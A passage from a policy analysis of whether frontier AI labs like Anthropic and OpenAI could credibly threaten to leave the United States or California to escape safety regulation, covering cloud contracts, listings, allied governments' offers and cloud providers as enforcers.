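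A London listing would have made Anthropic only slightly less dependent on the United States. British investors could have bought the shares more easily, and trading could have continued in London if American authorities stopped it in New York. In 2021 the New York Stock Exchange removed three Chinese state telecoms companies after President Trump banned Americans from investing in them, and their shares kept trading in Hong Kong. But those companies earned their money in China, while Anthropic would still have depended on American data centres and customers. An order blocking its payments would have hurt it wherever its shares traded.

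### What the fall in AI shares changes

Investors became much more nervous about AI in the weeks before Anthropic's listing because of high valuations, a change of leadership at Nvidia and public opposition to data centres. The Next Web reported that the Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5% on 5 November. The index fell another 2.3% on the day Anthropic began trading, and Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, notes that US indexes were at seven-month lows.

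Anthropic nevertheless sold 980 million shares instead of the planned 825 million, at a price above its initial range of $70 to $78. The shares opened at $111.50 and closed about 13% lower at $97.17, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat* (2026). American investors had still financed the largest offering in history during a sell-off. One strong debut doesn't show that they would do so again after a longer sell-off, and the cut to OpenAI's private round that autumn is a reason to doubt it.

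Anthropic also needs the market less now that it has sold the shares. The offering and the sale to its partners added about $105 billion to its cash and short-term investments, bringing the total to roughly $237 billion before fees and spending since September. That is close to the roughly $258 billion it would owe if it abandoned its three big cloud contracts. Investors can't demand their money back if the company leaves the United States, although the US government could freeze the money. But Anthropic couldn't use the same money both to pay what it owed the cloud providers and to buy new computing capacity, so it would have to raise more from investors soon after moving.

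A long slump would make leaving easier in some ways. If Anthropic's value halved to $750 billion, combining with a foreign partner worth just over $187 billion would leave Anthropic's shareholders with less than 80% of a new parent, provided the partner's shares hadn't fallen too. The founders would owe less tax on an exchange of shares, the company would owe less on moving its intellectual property, and employees would have less share wealth to lose. But a lab in a slump would have trouble raising money anywhere, and if its customers were also cutting spending, it might struggle to pay for the computing capacity it already had.

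## Partial moves abroad and bargaining over safety rules

A lab can influence safety laws without leaving the country if lawmakers think it might leave. Lawmakers may weaken a bill in advance to avoid driving away labs or investors. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, gives the example of Britain, where ministers delayed a general AI bill amid worries that overly detailed rules would deter investment.

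### The warning that rules drive AI work away

OpenAI made this argument about California in August 2024, when the state legislature was considering SB 1047. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans and would have let the state's attorney general enforce them. OpenAI (2024) told the bill's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, that the bill would lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state. It also quoted Representative Zoe Lofgren's warning that companies might incorporate elsewhere or stop releasing models in California. OpenAI said it preferred federal rules to a patchwork of state ones. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

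In March 2025, OpenAI used the phrase "regulatory arbitrage" to describe how China could benefit from American state laws. OpenAI (2025) told the White House that states can enforce these laws more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones. In this argument, Chinese labs catch up because they avoid compliance costs that American labs pay, and no lab moves abroad. Abiri reads the passage as a warning that AI development will move to places with minimal oversight, which goes further than what OpenAI wrote.

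A month later, however, OpenAI told the British government in a submission on copyright, quoted by Abiri, that companies decide where to train models based on "regulatory clarity, infrastructure cost, and ease of compliance", and that investment and talent follow.

A lab could move much of its computing abroad without leaving San Francisco. A fast-growing lab constantly needs sites for new data centres, and could choose a country with lighter rules each time. If OpenAI had put all the capacity it added in 2025 abroad, about two-thirds of its computing would have been outside the United States by the end of that year, without closing any American sites.

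Strict rules could also shift business to foreign labs even if no American lab moved abroad. If a US law delayed American models by six months, Amazon could offer its customers Chinese models that anyone can download.

Anthropic (2025) also warned the White House that American developers "may be forced to relocate operations overseas" if the country didn't build enough power supply, and proposed a target of 50 extra gigawatts for AI by 2027. It repeated the warning that July in *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan*. Its March submission to the White House supported mandatory safety testing if there was evidence that AI systems posed critical national security risks, so the company evidently didn't expect such a rule to drive it abroad.

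### Whether safety rules slow labs down

Abiri, a law professor, replies that well-designed rules usually cost companies much less than the companies claim, and so give them little reason to leave. The evidence for this varies in quality.

The best evidence concerns Europe, which people often present as a warning about over-regulation. Abiri draws on the legal scholar Anu Bradford, who attributes Europe's weakness in technology mainly to shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy rules, restrictive immigration policy and inflexible labour markets. This fits research on start-ups that moved to the United States, many of which seem to have gone for funding. In a survey by the British start-up network Tech Nation, 43% of founders said they were considering moving their headquarters abroad, which Tech Nation linked to shortages of talent and growth capital.

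Abiri also cites Britain's financial regulator, which lets some companies test new products under its supervision. Companies that completed the tests attracted 6.6 times as much investment as their peers. But the regulator chose which companies to admit, and it may have chosen companies that investors would have liked anyway. Another study that Abiri cites found a more believable 15% increase in funding.

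The US Food and Drug Administration's median time to review a new drug fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress let the agency charge companies fees and set deadlines for its reviews. A well-funded regulator can evidently work faster, but ten months would still be a very long wait for a frontier lab, since the best Chinese models are only months behind the best American ones.

Chinese labs have to follow rules too. Baidu had to hold back its chatbot, ERNIE Bot, for about six months while regulators assessed it, according to research that Abiri cites. Lawfare reports that more than 700 generative AI models had completed the required government filing by the end of 2025. These checks make it harder to argue that any American review before release would let an unregulated rival win the race, though they don't show that safety testing would be equally quick, because they are partly about political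 content.

Abiri accepts that bad rules can be expensive. The Dodd-Frank Act, which tightened American bank regulation after the 2008 financial crisis, raised banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year and hurt small banks most.

California is a more direct test of whether investors would leave. SB 53, a lighter successor to SB 1047, took effect in January 2026. Over the next five months, OpenAI and Anthropic, both based in San Francisco, raised $217 billion from private investors. But SB 53 mainly requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. The fundraising suggests that investors don't mind rules like these, but it can't show how they would react to a law that stopped a lab from training its next model.

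### How much a threat to leave is worth

Woodruff writes in Redwood Research's essay that because the government can block a move, AI companies can no longer use relocation as a bargaining chip to prevent regulation, as they have tried to do in the past.

A threat to leave is credible only if the lab would be better off leaving than obeying the law. Anthropic would still owe Google and Amazon about $214 billion if it abandoned their clouds. To outweigh that expense alone, a safety law would have to cost Anthropic about $21 billion a year for ten years, nearly a third of its annualized revenue in late 2026. Safety testing and reporting would cost far less.

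A ban on training more powerful models might cost that much, because a lab that obeyed it could lose most of its expected growth. A lab's threat to leave is therefore most believable when the law is strictest. But a Congress willing to pass such a ban would probably also forbid labs from moving abroad to evade it.

Woodruff's conclusion also depends on the president, who controls most of the powers that could stop a lab from leaving. If Congress passed a safety law over a president's objections, the president might not try very hard to keep labs from moving abroad to escape it. A lab's only remaining obstacles would then be its contracts and the shortage of compute abroad, which are serious but would not make a move illegal.

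Companies have made such threats before without carrying them out. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might leave the European Union if it couldn't comply with the planned AI Act. Within days he said OpenAI had no plans to leave, and it has since opened offices in Dublin and Paris. Leaving a foreign market would have been much easier than moving OpenAI out of the United States.

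A lab's threat to move abroad can sway lawmakers even when it is weak, if they don't know that. Lawmakers could ask the lab where it would get several gigawatts of compute, who would pay its cloud bills, and whether it had asked the White House about the move.

### New data centres, research teams and releases

Smaller threats are more credible than a threat to move the whole company because they would be easier to carry out. The lab could put its next data centre in another country, hire its next research team in London, or release a model somewhere else first. Each would be a real loss to the place that missed out, even if the lab remained an American company.

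Compute is the hardest of these to move for now. OpenAI couldn't have put all its new capacity abroad in 2025, because too little was available outside the United States and China. This will get easier as other countries finish their data centres. But a lab could escape a US safety law by training abroad only if the law covered just the training done in the United States. Congress could prevent this by applying the law to any model an American company trains, wherever the chips are.

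A lab can move research more quickly, since a team needs an office, remote access to chips, and the lab's models. Lawfare points out that an export control on model weights would cut off access for lab employees who aren't American citizens or permanent residents. That would include most people a lab hired locally in London. A research team abroad is useful for recruiting, but the US government could therefore stop much of its work with a single order.

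Labs can also choose where to release a model. In 2024 Meta said it would not release one of its advanced models in the European Union because regulation there was unpredictable. If a US law required approval before a model went on sale to Americans, a lab might launch it in Japan first. American users would dislike the delay, and some would blame the law. But the lab would lose sales in its largest market while it waited for approval, and the US government could use export controls to stop the foreign launch.

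### Moving between American states

Cloud contracts, stock listings and export controls tie a lab to the United States, but not to California. Anthropic could move its headquarters to Texas and keep the same suppliers, investors and federal protection. Threats to leave a state are therefore much more believable than threats to leave the country.

Tesla carried out such a threat. After a county kept its factory closed during the pandemic in 2020, its chief executive, Elon Musk, said the company would leave California, and it moved its headquarters to Texas the following year. Abiri correctly uses Tesla as an example of regulation working well, because California's requirement to sell zero-emission cars helped create its market. Tesla also kept its California factory, and the state's emissions rules still apply to every large carmaker that sells cars there.

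Wiener gave a similar answer to OpenAI in 2024. According to PYMNTS's *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill*, SB 1047 would have applied to any company doing business in California, so leaving the state would not have exempted a company. It would have had to give up its Californian customers to avoid the law. The bill also mainly covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, so it would have given the founder of a small company little reason to leave.

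Moving now offers even less protection, because New York and Illinois also have safety laws for frontier AI. Senator Scott Wiener's office describes those two laws and California's as the strongest in the country. A lab could still have good reasons to move to Texas, such as lower taxes or cheaper power, and if it did, California would lose tax revenue and jobs. OpenAI would have more trouble leaving than Anthropic would, because it committed to California's attorney general that it would stay.

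OpenAI's position has changed since 2024. In August 2026 it asked California for more regulation after cybersecurity incidents involving its systems (Fortune, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). That request makes it hard for OpenAI to threaten to leave the state over existing rules, even though it may have wanted stricter ones partly because smaller competitors would find them harder to follow.

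### Leicht's plan for attracting part of a lab

Allied governments could try to exploit the same weakness in the ties by attracting part of a lab when they can't attract all of it, as Leicht proposed in March 2026.

Besides the shortage of compute abroad, Leicht saw money and timing as obstacles to an outright bid for Anthropic. Anthropic wanted to go public before OpenAI. If it moved, it would have to reassure its investors and start over, perhaps with a disappointing London listing in late 2027. The timing no longer matters now that Anthropic has listed. But Leicht also argued that Anthropic wouldn't accept even a temporary setback because it believes the next few years will decide the future of AI, and that is still true.

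A public offer could do harm even if Anthropic did not intend to accept it. US officials know the company can't leave, so the offer wouldn't strengthen its position in Washington. It would help the administration portray Anthropic as disloyal, and the company would have to reject the offer publicly to avoid retaliation. That rejection would make it harder for Anthropic to agree to more modest plans later. Leicht therefore asked supporters of the idea to avoid open letters and big public statements.

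Leicht would prefer that allied democracies quietly attract "a sizeable minority" of American labs' compute, business and cooperation with governments. They would begin by asking the labs what they wanted, and could offer several things:

- **Government contracts.** Allied governments could buy AI systems for public administration and national security. These contracts tend to last for years, and governments could award them quickly.
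- **Pooled capital.** Pension funds, sovereign wealth funds and large established companies could invest together, to make up for smaller private capital markets.
- **Tax terms.** Countries could charge a lab less than the United States does on the profits it earns there.
- **Copyright and data rules.** Labs could train on data at least as freely as in the United States. Otherwise they might open large offices abroad but keep their most important work at home.
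- **Chips and power.** Countries that make chipmaking equipment could give friendly labs preferential access. Host governments could also issue permits faster for data centres and the power plants that supply them.

The tax offer would probably matter least. Suppose a lab made $50 billion a year in profit and recorded a tenth of it in Canada, which taxed that share at 15% while the US federal rate was 21%. Before any US tax on its foreign income, the lab would save $300 million a year, less than 1% of what Anthropic spends on compute. Canada would collect $750 million. Leicht admits the revenue wouldn't be impressive at first, but thinks even a small share could become important if AI replaces many workers and governments collect less income tax.

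Hosting data centres could also give these countries leverage beyond the labs. If they switched off a tenth of the computing capacity that runs the world's AI models, prices everywhere would rise, much as they do when a few oil producers cut supply. But a tenth is roughly all the AI computing capacity outside the United States and China, so these countries would have to act together, and the American companies that operate many of the data centres would resist.

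The plan depends on the US government tolerating it. Leicht suggests presenting it as investment in American companies and letting Washington set limits on technology transfer. Woodruff, however, expects a substantial backlash even if a lab moves its employees and data centres gradually. The November 2026 export rule exempts companies with American headquarters, which supports Leicht on data centres but gives no reason to expect the same tolerance for moving weights or leadership.

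Governments competing for labs with tax and copyright concessions might be tempted to offer weaker safety rules too, although Leicht doesn't propose this. Labs would have reason to ask for such rules. This kind of regulatory arbitrage is more plausible than a full departure because the lab would give up very little.

### Britain's offer to Anthropic

Britain had already begun a similar effort. In March 2026, London's mayor, Sadiq Khan, wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, inviting the company to expand there. He called the Pentagon's behaviour "a clear attempt to intimidate and punish Anthropic", according to B2B News' *London mayor invites Anthropic to expand in London* (2026). DIGIT reports that he also promised a "stable, proportionate and pro-innovation environment". According to Engadget's *The UK government reportedly wants Anthropic to expand its presence in London*,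 officials at the technology department worked on a proposal for a larger London office alongside the dual listing, and Amodei was due to visit in May.

Anthropic announced the larger London office in April, when it had just over 200 employees there. The new office will have room for 800 people, according to City AM's *UK chief executives scramble as Anthropic expands London AI hub*, which also gives the earlier headcount. About 60 of the employees were AI safety researchers, according to Mobile World Live's *Anthropic unveils large London office expansion* (2026).

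DIGIT partly credits the government's efforts. But OpenAI, which had no comparable dispute with the Pentagon, announced a permanent London office for 544 people at about the same time. By June, American AI companies were taking record amounts of office space in the city, according to *US AI giants are flocking to London* (Constantin, 2026). Anthropic would probably have expanded there anyway to hire researchers and serve customers, though the government's efforts may have enlarged the office or sped up the decision.

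The new office gave Britain little protection when the US government restricted Anthropic's best models in June. Prime Minister Keir Starmer's office lobbied for an exemption, but a source told the Telegraph there was "zero chance" of one (Koopman, 2026, *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*). US officials suggested that they would lift the restrictions for everyone or not at all, and two weeks later they lifted them for everyone.

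Britain lost access again in September, when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the British government's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models, until American officials had checked the models. Anthropic didn't share its Mythos model with the institute. In October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute would keep its early access (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*). Narayan warned that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

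British diplomacy therefore had some effect, but the US government still made the decision. This fits Leicht's view that a host country needs data centres for real leverage, because researchers in a local office can't run a model that the US government has cut off. Britain has had less success in attracting data centres. *Anthropic signs $45B compute deal with Britain's Nscale* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to pay the London company $45 billion over six years for compute located in West Virginia.

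Anthropic has also expanded slightly into Singapore, where it opened an office in October and signed an agreement with the government on AI safety and testing. Constantin (2026) notes in *Anthropic opens a Singapore office and signs an AI safety MOU* that the company gave no figures for spending or staff.

### Canada and the European Union after the June directive

Prime Minister Mark Carney's warning against depending on a single option applied to Canada itself, which had relatively few alternatives. In 2024 it had set aside C$2 billion for domestic AI computing. At Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt, that would pay for less than 40 megawatts.

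The European Union had launched a plan for "tech sovereignty" earlier in June, before the directive. Axios reports that the plan aims to expand data centres and chip production and to reduce dependence on foreign technology, including American AI and cloud companies. The directive gave the plan's supporters a good example of the risks of that dependence. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said Europe wanted to avoid "risky dependencies" on a single company or country.

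*The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models*, a July 2026 commentary from Brookings, argues that the embargo conflicts with the administration's own goal of selling American AI abroad. It also describes other countries' growing frustration with the United States and ambition to control their own AI. Leicht told Axios that some customers would use Chinese models as a backup, but that no country was close enough to the United States in data centres or chips to make the administration reconsider.

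Allies therefore had few ways to respond in the short term. Over five or ten years, more orders like the one in June could lead them to build the data centres that would make it easier for a lab to leave. A US government that wants to keep its labs therefore has a reason to use its power over them sparingly.

### Cloud companies as enforcers

The labs' dependence on a few suppliers could also make safety rules easier to enforce. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving cloud companies legal duties like those that already require banks to identify customers and airlines to refuse some passengers. A cloud company would have to protect model weights from theft, keep records of who used its chips, check some of what customers reported, and cut off customers who broke the rules.

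Cloud companies already have much of the information they would need, because they bill customers for their use of chips. Suppose a law required labs to report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a threshold that President Biden used in a 2023 executive order. An H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second in a common format for training, and a large training run might achieve 40% of that. At that rate, 100,000 chips would perform 4 × 10¹⁹ operations per second and reach the threshold in about 29 days. Amazon could estimate a customer's total operations from the number of chips and the hours of use, without looking at the customer's data.

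A cloud company could also probably tell whether a customer was training a model or running a finished one, since the two use hardware differently. But Heim and colleagues say it can't currently check what data went into a model, or whether the lab ran a particular safety test, without access to the customer's code and data. They hope confidential computing, which protects data while a chip processes it, will eventually let labs prove such things without revealing their secrets.

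Labs would have strong reasons to obey the rules. A lab might treat a fine as a business expense, but OpenAI and Anthropic couldn't operate for a day without rented chips. The rules would also only need to cover a few suppliers and very large customers, so most cloud users wouldn't notice them.

The arrangement has some weaknesses. A lab could split successive stages of training between Amazon and Google so that neither saw the total computing power used, and a regulator would have to combine their records. Amazon would lose a lot of money by cutting off Anthropic, so it would need to face a serious penalty for failing to act. Google would have to monitor its own lab. Heim and colleagues would apply the rules to a company's internal use of chips too, but an outside inspector would be more credible there.

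No American law does most of this, either. Heim and colleagues based their example on Biden's executive order, which told the government to make cloud companies identify foreign customers and report some of those customers' training runs. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025.

Cloud companies might also try to escape the rules. Heim and colleagues warn that AI work could move to countries with less oversight unless other governments adopt similar rules. They also warn that American cloud companies could lose foreign customers, especially governments, that don't want them to share information with Washington. A well-written US law could cover an American cloud company's foreign sites, so the company couldn't escape it just by building in Norway. But it could sell those sites to local owners, or lose business to a foreign competitor outside the law. The US government could respond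 by making record-keeping a condition of exporting chips to those foreign companies, which would work as long as they had no good alternative to American chips.

### Rules for anyone who sells in a market

Lawmakers can also reduce the benefit of moving by choosing carefully what brings a lab under a rule.

| The rule applies to a lab that | How the lab could avoid it | Main obstacle |
| --- | --- | --- |
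| Trains models in the territory | Train the next model elsewhere | Little available compute outside the US and China |
| Has its headquarters or legal home there | Move the company | Small between US states, very large between countries |
| Sells to customers there | Leave the market | Competitors take the customers |
| Rents chips from a company the government can command | Find other suppliers | Most other suppliers need American chips |

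The European Union's AI Act uses the third approach. It covers developers that offer general-purpose models in the EU, wherever they are based, and allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide revenue for breaking its rules on those models. At Anthropic's late 2026 revenue pace, the maximum fine would be about $2 billion. A similar US law would still apply to Anthropic if it moved to Toronto, unless it stopped selling to Americans.

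This approach works best for large markets. A lab might withdraw from a small country rather than change a model for it, but it could hardly give up the US market. A law that covers only sales would also miss models that a lab trains and uses internally, perhaps for months before release or without ever releasing them. California's SB 53 partly deals with this by requiring large developers to send state officials summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risks from internal use. A government would need authority over the lab or its suppliers to prevent dangerous internal use.

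The US government has that authority over today's leading labs but might not use it for safety. In 2026 it punished Anthropic over a military contract and, for a time, kept new models from British safety testers. A power to make Amazon cut off a lab for running a dangerous model could also let a president punish a lab for its politics. Congress could reduce this risk by listing the violations that justify cutting off a lab and requiring a judge's approval, except in the first few days of an emergency. Labs would then have less reason to leave and would find it harder to present a safety rule as a political attack.
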